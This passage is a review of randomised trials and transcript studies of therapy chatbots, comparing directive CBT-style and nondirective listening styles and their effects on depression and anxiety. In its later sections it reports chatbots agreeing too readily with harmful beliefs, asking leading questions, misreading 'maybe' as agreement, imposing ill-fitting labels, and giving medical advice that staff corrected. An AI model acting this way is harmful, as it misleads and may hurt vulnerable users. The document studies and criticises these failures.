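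| Outcome and control group | Trials | *d* (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depression, all controls | 10 | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) |
| Depression, compared with a book | 5 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.30) |
| Depression, compared with a waiting list | 3 | −0.19 (−0.33 to −0.05) |
| Depression, compared with usual care | 2 | −0.09 (−0.39 to 0.21) |
| Anxiety, all controls | 8 | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |

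If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6.5, the average effect on depression is about 2.6 points. But results varied widely between trials, and chance doesn't explain 68% of that variation (*I*²). Yuan and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of −1.09 to 0.30 standard deviations, which is where the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably fall. The next chatbot could therefore work very well, not at all, or slightly worse than its control.

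The average may also overstate the benefit. When the researchers split the trials by chatbot type, the effects were −0.25 for eight chatbots that retrieved written replies and −0.27 for two generative ones. No weighted average of those two figures can equal the overall −0.40. The subgroup analyses apparently gave large trials more weight than the main analysis did, and with that weighting the overall effect would be about −0.26, or 1.7 points on the PHQ-9. Small trials therefore found larger benefits than big ones, and a test for this pattern was significant (*p* = .031). The pattern would appear if small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, though a method for estimating missing studies found none.

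Chatbots did better against books than against waiting lists, which is odd because a book should help at least a little. This is probably because of which trials fell into each group. A trial in Malawi supplied 487 of the 814 people in the waiting-list comparisons and found almost no effect (−0.07). The five trials with books had only 312 people in total. The differences in the table are therefore weak evidence about whether books or waiting lists are harder for a chatbot to outperform.

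The anxiety result is more consistent, with no more variation between trials than chance would produce (*I*² = 0%). The interval is narrow enough to make even a small average benefit unlikely. This is surprising because Schünemann and colleagues found that nondirective human therapy falls furthest behind other treatments in studies of anxiety disorders. If the chatbots had delivered what makes structured therapy work, their advantage should have been clearest for anxiety.

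Yuan and colleagues suggest that the chatbots left out exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. Only one of the ten trials included it. Exposure is among the more directive parts of CBT, and it is hard to automate because someone has to judge how much fear a person can manage. The chatbots may have done badly on anxiety because they taught people about their thoughts without getting them to face the feared situation. No trial has tested this by comparing versions of the same chatbot with and without exposure.

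Yuan and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for both depression and anxiety. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot and scored their own symptoms. Several trials also reported too little detail to show that recruiters couldn't predict which group the next person would join. These problems could have inflated the benefit for depression, although they should have done the same for anxiety.

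### The bond with the app

Woebot's users often wrote about it as if it were a person. In the 2017 trial, one called it "a fun little dude" and another hoped they could be friends forever. Researchers have since used the Working Alliance Inventory to measure these feelings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Helper | Bond | Overall alliance | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woebot, app users | 3.8 | Not given | Woebot Health staff, quoted by Karkosz and colleagues |
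| Woebot, teenagers | 4.30 | 3.73 | Gleason and colleagues |
| Clinician leading group CBT, same trial | 4.25 | 3.63 | Gleason and colleagues |
| Fido | 3.25 | 2.71 | Karkosz and colleagues |
| Traditional CBT with a therapist | 4.0 | Not given | Earlier research, quoted by Karkosz and colleagues |

(The bond scores from Gleason and colleagues are medians and the others are averages.)

Woebot's scores are about as high as those for human therapists, but the comparison is biased in Woebot's favor. The teenagers met the clinician at most four times, in an online group where cameras had to be on only during introductions, while Woebot was available every day and talked to each of them alone. The score of 3.8 came from people who were using the app, so it leaves out anyone who had disliked Woebot and deleted it.

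Woebot Health staff also co-wrote the reports of both sets of Woebot scores. Fido's developers had an interest in a high score too, and had predicted at least 4, but they reported one well below that. The biggest complaint about Fido was that it often failed to understand users. Users who felt better understood reported a much stronger alliance (*r* = .79). The gap between Woebot and Fido may therefore reflect how well each program interpreted messages more than how directive it was.

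There is less evidence about Wysa. Im and Woo say that its users described a strong sense of rapport and often mentioned messages such as "You're not alone," but neither of the Wysa studies in their review measured alliance with a questionnaire. Meinert and colleagues interviewed only four Wysa users, all NHS patients, who disagreed about its tone. One found the app "very judgement free", while another warned that a vulnerable person could take it as sarcastic or critical. In the Canadian trial, most complaints were about Wysa's conversational abilities, and one person left in the first week because they disliked talking to it.

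A strong bond isn't always good for the user. After Gleason and colleagues withdrew the app, two of the 71 teenagers in the Woebot group said, unprompted, that they missed it. By then, one had worsening anxiety and the other had intrusive thoughts. The researchers did not consider Woebot responsible, and two cases can't show whether losing the app worsened their symptoms. But researchers can't use an alliance score taken while people still have the app to distinguish a helpful working relationship from one that is hard to give up.

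### The missing nondirective version

These trials give fairly good evidence that a directive chatbot can reduce depression more than general reading material or no help, at least for a few weeks. They can't show that directiveness is the reason, because the chatbot and control groups differed in too many other ways.

| Comparison | What both groups got | What only the chatbot group got | Depression |
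| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woebot and an e-book | Information about mental health | CBT lessons, sympathy, mood tracking, reminders and conversation | Better with Woebot |
| Fido and a CBT workbook | CBT lessons and regular emails about use | Conversation | No clear difference |
| Woebot and group CBT | CBT lessons and practice | A program in place of a clinician | No worse with Woebot |
| Wysa and no help | Questionnaires | Everything in the app, and weekly reminders to use it | Better with Wysa |

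The Fido trial is the most informative about what might cause any benefit, because its control group also learned CBT. The chatbot had no clear advantage over that group. One explanation is that CBT lessons help whether they come from a program or a book, which would favour the directive style. But the researchers also emailed both groups every few days to ask how much they had used their materials, and these emails may have served as reminders, which the e-book readers in the Woebot trial never got. Both groups may instead have simply recovered with time.

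Users' comments also don't clearly show that the lessons, the most directive part of a Woebot session, were what helped. When Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked what had been best about Woebot, 12 people mentioned something they had learned, but only two of them mentioned insight into their thoughts, which is what CBT mainly tries to teach. Nine people named the daily check-ins and seven named Woebot's empathy or personality. A nondirective chatbot could provide all of these except the lessons on thinking errors. However, people don't always know what helped them.

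In studies of depression, supportive therapy from human therapists beats control conditions by at least as much as CBT chatbots do. A listening chatbot would probably achieve less than a human listener, but it might still beat an e-book. The MYLO trials can't show whether it would, because every participant used one of the two programs being compared.

A direct test would give both groups Woebot's check-ins, sympathy, reminders and mood graphs. One group would also get the lesson on thinking errors, while the other would get a few open questions about whatever was on their minds.

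## Trials of generative chatbots and of therapy bots against general ones

Woebot and Fido taught prewritten lessons. A generative chatbot can suggest a breathing exercise in one message and ask an open question in the next, so it is harder to say which style its users received. Researchers have tested several generative chatbots on people with symptoms of depression or anxiety. Two of these trials compared a chatbot built for therapy with ordinary ChatGPT, which is probably the closest anyone has come to testing how structure affects clinical symptoms.

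### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States built Therabot three times. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the first two attempts. The researchers began the first model in 2019 and trained it on conversations from peer-support websites. When a researcher typed that they were depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it didn't want to get out of bed. They trained the second on transcripts of educational psychotherapy footage. It answered the same question with "Mm hmm, go on," and by about the fifth question it had usually traced the user's problem to a parent.

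The second version shows a risk in designing nondirective chatbots. It had learned a listening therapist's phrases but also a tendency to interpret what the user said, so within a few messages it went from offering nothing to imposing a framing.

More than 100 people spent three years writing scenarios and suitable replies for the third version. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes these as simulated CBT sessions. The finished chatbot chose among empathy, validation, a targeted intervention and a request to hear more. In Heron's terms, empathy and validation are mostly supporting, a request to hear more is exploring, and a targeted intervention would usually be informing or prescribing.

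Some of Therabot's replies would suit a nondirective chatbot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives an example of a reply to a user who feels nervous and overwhelmed: "Let's take a step back and ask why you feel that way." But users also asked it for ways to cope with insomnia and for advice before events they were dreading. Therabot therefore mixed directive and nondirective styles, and we can't classify it more exactly without a count of each kind of reply.

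Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues tested Therabot on 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and for another four they could use it without prompts. The figures below come from The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the trial.

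| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score, Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score, waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety, *d* in Therabot's favour | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns, *d* in Therabot's favour | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

Dartmouth's announcement highlights a 51% average fall in symptoms among users with depression, but the waiting-list group improved more than half as much. The difference in improvement at eight weeks was 3.7 points, which gives a *d* of roughly 0.6 when divided by the standard deviation of the changes (about 6 points). This is still a good result, and only seven people withdrew.

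It is less clear what caused the effect. John Torous, a psychiatrist who wasn't involved, told the New York Times that talking to ChatGPT, or even playing Tetris, might have had a similar effect. In MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network also criticises the comparison with a waiting list and adds that Therabot's developer ran the trial. Jacobson called the comparison "reasonable enough", because most people with these conditions get no treatment. That is a fair defence for a test of whether Therabot is better than nothing, but it doesn't help compare directive and nondirective styles.

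Therabot users averaged 6.18 hours and 260 messages, according to CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by the Dartmouth centre where the developers work. Fido's users averaged 79 minutes. Therabot's average alliance score was 3.59, close to the 3.73 that teenagers gave Woebot, and the researchers consider it comparable to scores in outpatient therapy. The standard deviation was 1.27, though, so many users must have felt a much weaker connection than the average suggests.

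Accounts differ on whether staff reviewed Therabot's messages before or after they were sent. The Star reports that a person reviewed every message beforehand. According to The Mental Elf, staff read messages afterwards and contacted participants if Therabot had said something inappropriate. The second account is more likely, because staff who could block a bad message would not have needed to correct it later. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and made 13 corrections, for example when Therabot gave medical advice. That is about one correction for every 2,000 messages that users sent. The trial therefore tested Therabot under staff supervision, and Heinz says that no generative chatbot is ready to work in mental health without it.

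### ChatMind against ChatGPT

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used the kind of comparison Torous had asked for. Their therapy chatbot, ChatMind, follows solution-focused brief therapy, a short, structured approach focused on goals. In each session, it asked about the user's problem and expectations, then guided the user towards a solution or a small step that would help.

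One group had three ChatMind sessions a week for three weeks. A second group had three conversations a week with the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran mainly on GPT-4o. The researchers told this group to talk for at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them, as if they were using an AI therapy chatbot. A third group only filled in questionnaires. Participants were native English speakers who weren't being treated for a psychiatric condition. The researchers enrolled 185 people and analysed data from 147.

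A few months later, *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger trial of 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety. For 28 days, they used Nancy, ChatGPT or an e-book about mental health, or stayed on a waiting list. Nancy runs on PsyLLM, a language model specialised for psychological counselling.

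The table gives differences in points on each questionnaire, with 95% intervals. A negative number means the first group named had fewer symptoms or improved more.

| Comparison | Depression (PHQ-9) | Anxiety (GAD-7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatMind and questionnaires only | −2.67 (−4.74 to −0.60) | −1.98 (−4.39 to 0.43) |
| ChatGPT and questionnaires only | −2.47 (−4.61 to −0.34) | −1.41 (−3.68 to 0.85) |
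| ChatMind and ChatGPT | −0.19 (−2.59 to 2.20) | −0.57 (−2.83 to 1.70) |
| Nancy and waiting list | −2.95 (−4.35 to −1.54) | −1.90 (−3.24 to −0.56) |
| Nancy and e-book | −5.81 (−7.23 to −4.38) | −3.35 (−4.70 to −2.00) |
| Nancy and ChatGPT | −2.13 (−3.66 to −0.59) | −1.58 (−3.08 to −0.08) |

ChatMind and ChatGPT did about equally well, and both did better than questionnaires alone on the PHQ-9. Neither clearly affected anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale that also measures how much depression interferes with life. The trial is too small to prove that the two chatbots are equivalent, since the interval for the difference in depression scores includes an advantage of more than 2 points for either.

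ChatMind's effect on depression is also only barely statistically significant. The researchers made eight planned comparisons using one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. After correction, the *p* was .046. A two-tailed test would roughly double it, making the effect nonsignificant.

Many people left the study, but the paper gives two sets of figures. According to the text, 36% of the ChatMind group, 40% of the ChatGPT group and 35% of the third group missed the final survey. A table lists dropout as 66%, 47% and 44%, and the researchers' test for unequal dropout matches the table. If the table is right, the structured chatbot had the highest dropout rate. Kuta and colleagues suggest that its fixed format may have put some users off, but they also mention that people needed a promotional code to access the app.

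ChatMind's completion rate also looks worse, with 39% of its users completing all nine sessions against 62% of ChatGPT users. But the researchers could see whether someone had started a ChatMind session, whereas ChatGPT users only confirmed each week that they had done theirs. Some of the gap may therefore come from ChatGPT users reporting sessions they hadn't done.

Barbora Kuta worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped to develop the app. She also recruited the participants, some of them through another of the company's apps, but researchers outside the company analysed the data. The team had predicted that ChatMind would do better than ChatGPT, so allegiance to the app can't easily explain why the two tied. The company's involvement could have inflated both chatbots' lead over the group that got nothing, because the only reward for taking part was access to ChatMind, and people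 who want a chatbot may be more likely to report that one helped.

### What Nancy's lead could mean

Nancy outperformed ChatGPT by about 2 points on the PHQ-9 (*d* = 0.44) and by less on the GAD-7 (*d* = 0.35). This is consistent with the ChatMind trial, whose interval includes a difference of that size. If the result holds up, a specialised chatbot can relieve symptoms more than a general one over a month.

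The trial's other comparisons are a reason for caution, however. Nancy's users finished 5.81 points better than the e-book group but only 2.95 points better than the waiting list, so the e-book group finished nearly 3 points worse than people who got nothing. On anxiety, it finished about 1.5 points worse. An e-book might do no good, but it seems unlikely to do that much harm.

Disappointment could explain part of the e-book result, if people had joined hoping for a chatbot, and missing scores, which Zhu and colleagues estimated statistically, could explain more of it. Whatever distorted that result might also have affected the ChatGPT group. By the same subtraction, ChatGPT's users did only about 0.8 points better than the waiting list, compared with a 2.5-point advantage over questionnaires alone in the ChatMind trial.

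Users rated Nancy and ChatGPT about equally for empathy (35.49 and 34.92), and they exchanged only slightly more messages with Nancy on the days they used it. So if Nancy is better, the reason is probably what it said. Zhu and colleagues credit "domain-specific therapeutic alignment", meaning that the model was trained for counselling. That could involve more exercises, better questions or fewer lists of tips, each with different implications for the choice of style.

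### Why ChatGPT is not a nondirective control

Nobody had planned the ChatGPT conversations in these trials, but they may still have been directive, because a general chatbot tends to answer a problem with advice. The trials therefore do not clearly compare directive therapy with free conversation.

If a student told each chatbot that she had failed an exam and couldn't face her course, ChatMind would probably ask what she hopes will be different, then what small step she could manage this week. ChatGPT would more likely express sympathy and list several things to try, starting with an email to her tutor. ChatMind steers the process more, because it moves every user from problem to goal to step, while ChatGPT may steer the content more, because it supplies more of the ideas. The effects of these two differences could cancel out, so symptom scores could be equal even if each difference has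 an effect.

ChatGPT's style also depends on the user. Someone who asks for a thought record will get one, and someone who says she only wants to vent may get mostly sympathy. Kuta and colleagues made a therapeutic style more likely by telling people to treat ChatGPT as a therapy chatbot. Some of that group may have received ordinary CBT, since the model's training data presumably included a great deal about it.

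### Both styles in one app

The British company Limbic makes a generative chatbot, Limbic Care, whose "Let's Chat" feature offers active listening and empathy based on person-centred principles. Another part teaches CBT through short lessons and exercises. A third, the guided session, asks questions to work out what is keeping a problem going, then recommends suitable exercises.

The company's researchers randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, none of them in therapy, to six weeks with the app or with a PDF workbook containing the same CBT material. People spent longer with the app than with the workbook (61 minutes against 16), but they didn't improve more. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.97 points with the app and 2.81 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.70 points with the app and 3.46 with the workbook, a difference that was not significant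 after adjustment.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a review of such trials, point out that the two groups' anxiety scores differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start. The trial's researchers adjusted for this difference. The result is close to Fido's. When both groups have the same CBT lessons, delivering the lessons through conversation makes people use them more but does not clearly improve their symptoms.

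The researchers then looked at which parts of the app people had used. People who did more guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety and in a measure of how far symptoms disrupted work and social life. Neither use of "Let's Chat" nor use of the lessons or exercises alone was associated with improvement. Taken at face value, this favours a chatbot that first explores a problem and then directs the user.

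But people chose for themselves which features to use, and only 30% completed a guided session, while 82% sent at least one message in "Let's Chat". Those who completed an 11-minute guided session may have been more motivated to begin with, as with Wysa's heavier users. People may also have turned to "Let's Chat" on their worst days, which would make listening look less useful than it was. When the researchers compared people who had completed a guided session with others who had done some CBT in the app or the workbook, the groups no longer differed on anxiety or depression, and the guided-session group did better only on the measure of disruption. Limbic could find out whether these choices explain the results by randomly switching "Let's Chat" or guided sessions off for some users.

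### Kai and a perinatal chatbot

The largest trial of a conversational chatbot in this group tested Kai, which works through messaging apps. Kai combines conversation with exercises from CBT and related therapies, daily check-ins, journaling and short lessons, and it can pass at-risk users to a human. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai, weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or a waiting list.

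Kai reduced anxiety more than either alternative, and reduced depression more than the waiting list. Its users also gained more in well-being and life satisfaction, and kept that advantage three months later, though many people had stopped answering by then. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. Students rated Kai and the human therapists equally warm and professional, and 61% were still using Kai after 12 weeks. They also became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, which could mean they no longer needed it or that Kai was taking its place.

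*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* describes what is probably the same trial. Among people who started in the clinical range for anxiety, 56.5% of those using the AI were out of it by the end, compared with 10.4% of those in group therapy. For depression, the shares were 46.5% and 26.4%.

The 10.4% is surprisingly low. According to Dolan, group therapy was no better than the waiting list for anxiety, so Kai's advantage over it is less impressive than it sounds. A group that meets for 90 minutes a week may not suit anxious students, or these particular groups may not have worked well. Anat Shoshani, the lead researcher, is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, so the trial raises the same doubts about allegiance as the trials of human therapy. The therapy groups covered coping strategies similar to Kai's, so the trial compared two ways of delivering a directive treatment.

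Shoshani attributes the anxiety result to Kai being available when people panicked, for example late at night or just before a difficult conversation. Directive and nondirective chatbots would both have this advantage.

Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports a null result from a recent trial covering the period around birth. A chatbot can fail in this period for reasons unrelated to its style, such as users having few symptoms to begin with. In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a pilot with 30 pregnant women and new mothers, both groups had low depression and anxiety scores at the start, which left little room for improvement.

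### What the pooled trials can show

Zhang and colleagues pooled 14 randomised trials of chatbots that generate some or all of their replies. On average, the chatbots reduced symptoms by 0.30 standard deviations (interval 0.004 to 0.59). The effect was 0.49 for depression and 0.43 for anxiety, but the anxiety result was not significant. Results varied so much that the effect in a new trial could plausibly be anywhere from −0.85 to 1.67. None of the 14 trials had a low risk of bias. The paper reports 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes it lists for the 14 trials add up to 2,375, so the total probably includes some people more than once.

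*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026), a newer analysis of 20 trials, found a smaller benefit. The effect on depression was −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02), where a negative number favours the chatbot, but the interval included zero under a stricter method. The effect on anxiety was −0.14 and not significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. These effects are no larger than the −0.40 that Yuan and colleagues found for depression with CBT chatbots, most of them scripted, so trials have yet to show that the more natural conversation of generative chatbots brings more relief.

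Neither analysis sorts chatbots into directive and nondirective. Zhang and colleagues come closest by separating "task-oriented" chatbots, which help with exercises, information or skills, from "social-oriented" ones, which mainly offer company and emotional support. Social-oriented chatbots had an effect of 0.77 and task-oriented ones almost none (0.007), a statistically significant difference (*p* = .04). Zhang and colleagues suggest that warmth builds an alliance, which then relieves distress, much as Rogers would have predicted.

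The two categories, however, do not correspond well to directive and nondirective styles. The 14 trials include one in which ChatGPT told surgical patients about their anaesthetic and two in which chatbots helped students practise spoken English. These chatbots would presumably count as task-oriented, and they were unlikely to do much for depression. A companion chatbot, though, can give a lot of advice. In the wider review, 14 of the 26 studies did not state a guiding theory, which makes their chatbots hard to classify in any other way.

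Zhang and colleagues also excluded trials in which the control group used a chatbot, because they wanted to measure the effect of having one at all. That is sensible for their purpose, but it removes the trials that could compare two chatbot styles directly.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, group trials with university students by the strength of the control group and by the chatbot's technical design. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, covers a review that recommends trials of approaches other than CBT, such as mindfulness and acceptance and commitment therapy. Both of these also teach exercises, so such trials would widen the range of approaches tested but still not include a nondirective chatbot.

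Even if someone classified every trial by style, ideally from transcripts, trials of different styles would still differ in their models, users, control groups and developers, and any of these could produce a gap in results. A comparison across trials might still reveal a very large difference between styles, or suggest that one style loses more users, and either finding would be worth following up.

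Comparing separate trials of directive and nondirective chatbots would be a poor way to detect small differences between the styles. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the true effects of different trials have a standard deviation of about 0.58. Given that variation, ten trials of each style, with 100 people in each trial, would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.8 or larger. Detecting a difference of 0.2, the size of the difference between human therapies, would require roughly 150 trials of each style. A single trial comparing two versions of the same chatbot could detect that difference with a small fraction of the participants.

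## What chatbots do in a session, and whose account of the problem prevails

Trials of generative chatbots measured symptoms, but most did not establish whether users had received a directive or nondirective style. Transcripts can show this. Researchers either classify each reply by what it does, such as asking, advising or reassuring, or have experts judge its quality. Transcripts can also help reveal whether a chatbot imposed its own account of a problem, because they record what the user said about it and how the chatbot interpreted it.

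### Chatbots and therapists answering the same messages

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, wrote two sets of messages from imaginary clients. One client has to choose between a girlfriend and the family's wishes. The other describes depression and social anxiety and eventually mentions suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to each message, and the researchers sent the same messages to seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika. Two raters coded the replies with an inventory of techniques used in different schools of therapy. The table gives the average count per therapist or chatbot.

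| What the reply did | Therapists | Chatbots | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 | .001 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 | .003 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 | .02 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 | .02 |
| Affirmed something the client said or did | 0.8 | 2.3 | .045 |
| Sympathised | 2.1 | 3.3 | .16 |

The researchers compared eight kinds of remark, and only the differences in questions and suggestions would stay significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The chatbots also wrote more, about 1,415 words each against 393. Longer replies have room for more of every kind of remark, which may account for some of the extra suggestions but can't explain why the chatbots asked for detail half as often.

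In Heron's terms, the chatbots did more prescribing and informing than the therapists, so they were more directive. They also did more supporting, which his scheme treats as nondirective, but they lacked exploration.

The therapists then read conversations from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which was which. Some of their objections were about how the chatbots framed the clients' problems. Pi told the client it was unfortunate that the girlfriend had reacted "with anger and threats", and one therapist thought this unfair to a woman the chatbot had been told almost nothing about. After two messages, Replika told the other client that what they described sounded like symptoms of social anxiety. About half the therapists liked this because it described symptoms and made them seem normal, while the other half worried that a client would take it as a diagnosis.

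The therapists' comments also reflect their own preferences about style. One said that a good counsellor shouldn't give clients action items, yet a CBT therapist does so in every session, as Abe's therapist did with his Action Plan. The study is also limited because the client's next message was the same whatever the chatbot said, so the chatbots' questions went unanswered, and because the chatbots dated from May 2024, several generations ago.

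### The default style of newer models

Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, tested more recent models in June 2026. They used no system prompt, so the replies show each model's default style. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 54 messages about everyday upsets, ranging from pure venting to requests for practical help. Two coders with clinical training sorted the 162 replies without knowing which model wrote them.

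| What the reply contained | Share of replies |
| --- | --- |
| Validation, such as empathy or reassurance | 89.5% |
| Suggestions for handling the emotion | 84.6% |
| An explanation of the user's feelings | 67.3% |
| Practical suggestions | 49.4% |
| Questions or invitations to reflect | 35.2% |
| A name for an emotion that the user hadn't named | 32.1% |

Nearly twice as many replies explained the user's feelings as invited the user to explore them. But the models differed a lot. Claude asked questions or invited reflection in about two thirds of its replies, and Gemini in fewer than a tenth. Claude and GPT-5.5 each introduced a new emotion label in about a fifth of their replies, which implies that Gemini did so in roughly half. A user who switches between general-purpose chatbots may therefore get a different style without realising it.

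These figures may overstate how directive the models are. Each conversation ended after one reply, which left no room for questions before advice. Some messages were requests for help, and advice was the right response to those. The same three models also wrote the messages, which probably differ from what upset people write.

A model told to act as a clinician behaves differently. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) at the health technology company Sword Health gave such a prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra, and compared the models with human therapists in transcripts of CBT and closely related therapies. Another language model sorted the turns into ten "moves", such as inquiry, interpretation and skill building. It agreed with five psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

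In one test, the models wrote the next reply at each point in a real session. They asked questions far more often than the human therapists had, and often kept asking after the patient had said enough to move on. They continued exercises that the therapist had started but almost never started their own. In another test, the models ran whole sessions with simulated patients. GPT's rate of questions nearly halved and its rate of reflection tripled, so the style of the conversation so far seems to affect a model's replies a great deal.

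Newer models can't fully explain the difference from Scholich and colleagues' results, because Notsu and colleagues tested models from about the same period as Baldo and colleagues, and most of those models asked few questions. The clinician prompt is a more likely explanation. Someone who vents to a general chatbot will probably get sympathy, an explanation and advice, while a product with a clinician prompt may ask many questions and teach very little. That style is poor CBT, and it isn't client-centred therapy either, because Rogers told therapists not to probe.

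Developers may find the balance hard to correct by prompting alone. When Baldo and colleagues described the ten moves in the system prompt, the models' behaviour hardly changed. Making the models choose a move before writing each reply roughly halved the average gap between models and humans, but skill building still made up at most 2% of moves in sessions the models led.

### How well a chatbot performs CBT

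In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session each with a CBT chatbot. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the participants were students and the sessions lasted 30 minutes. A second model monitored the conversation and signaled when the chatbot should move from building rapport to understanding the problem, then to trying a technique, and then to finishing. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has a maximum score of 66 and a usual competence threshold of 40.

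Thirty of the 65 sessions reached the threshold. Many human therapists probably fell short too, since their average across 18 earlier studies was only 40.3. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1, which did not differ significantly from the human average in the six best-conducted studies.

The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on CBT-specific skills, including identifying key beliefs, guiding people to their own discoveries and adapting the technique to the person. The comparison is rough because the raters knew they were scoring a chatbot and the scale was meant for recordings, where raters can hear tone of voice.

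A competence score also doesn't measure whether the student felt better afterwards. Experts and users can disagree about style, as they did over Terblanche and Brown's two chatbots. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study complained about suggestions, but in the University of Manchester experiments suggestions made people feel better. The experts could still be right, since a user may not notice that a chatbot has misdescribed her problem. But their judgement is evidence about the quality of the conversation, and only a trial can show how the conversation affects users.

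### Labels that don't fit

Researchers at Brown University spent 18 months collecting examples of chatbots going wrong when told to act as counsellors. Their paper, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), drew on 137 sessions. In 110 of them, seven peer counsellors trained in CBT tried out prompts on themselves, using GPT, Claude and Llama models, and discussed the results in weekly groups. The researchers simulated the other 27 by cutting off real peer-counselling conversations after a client's message and having a model write the next reply. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the simulated sessions.

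The researchers identified 15 ethical risks, several of which involve imposing a framing on the user. One is applying a method rigidly. In multiple sessions, the chatbot classified completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, which in CBT means seeing things as all good or all bad. The label would fit "I failed one exam, so I'm useless," but not "My boss is going to sack me," which is a prediction and might be accurate. A user who gets the same label for both learns little about either, and may stop looking for a new job when she needs one.

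Chatbots also risk dismissing the user's circumstances. In one simulated session, a client from the Global South had broken family rules and was sad to see how much this had hurt their mother. The chatbot answered that the client's worth did not depend on another person's words or actions, though the client's message was not about worth. The reply turned sadness about a mother into a problem of self-esteem, a standard topic in self-help books. A peer counsellor noticed something similar in another session, where the chatbot talked about independence and personal boundaries to a user worried about their role in the family.

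The third problem is poor collaboration. The chatbots wrote at such length that one psychologist found the session "more like a lecture", and they proposed solutions without asking for more context. This makes the other two problems worse. A wrong label does little harm if the user gets a chance to reject it, but after four paragraphs of explanation she may not know where to start correcting it.

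The study was designed to identify kinds of problems rather than count them, so it can't be used to estimate how often users would encounter one. The evidence from the 110 self-counselling sessions consists of what counsellors said in discussion groups, and the researchers did not code the transcripts. In the simulations, the client had been talking to a human, so the researchers could not observe how a client would have responded to the chatbot. The counsellors' sessions date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the models they used, such as GPT-3.5, were even older.

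The psychologists also criticised the chatbots for agreeing too readily, including with a client's belief that her father wished she had never been born. The same chatbots could override a user's account in one session and accept it too easily in another. Making them less directive might stop them overriding users, but it could also make them agree even more readily.

### A chatbot that finds the evidence first

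*Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines imposed framing in more detail, though it doesn't use the term. Cognitive restructuring is the part of CBT in which a person identifies an unhelpful thought, weighs the evidence for it and replaces it with a more balanced one. The researchers worked with five mental health professionals to design CRBot, a GPT-4 chatbot. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23, none with severe symptoms, had 95 conversations with it, and four other professionals reviewed the transcripts.

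The reviewers thought CRBot followed the three steps well. One said its questions were similar to those she would ask herself. But they also found several ways in which it steered users towards an answer:

- It asked leading questions, some of which ended in "right?" A reviewer warned that anxious people will often agree with such a question whether or not they believe it.
- It offered evidence against the user's thought before the user had looked for any.
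- It praised users in terms that sounded like marks for schoolwork. One user gave an example that hardly counted as one, and CRBot called it great.
- It treated "maybe" as a yes, although a reviewer said that clients who say "maybe" are often closer to no.
- It challenged feelings that may have been reasonable, such as anger at someone who had behaved badly.

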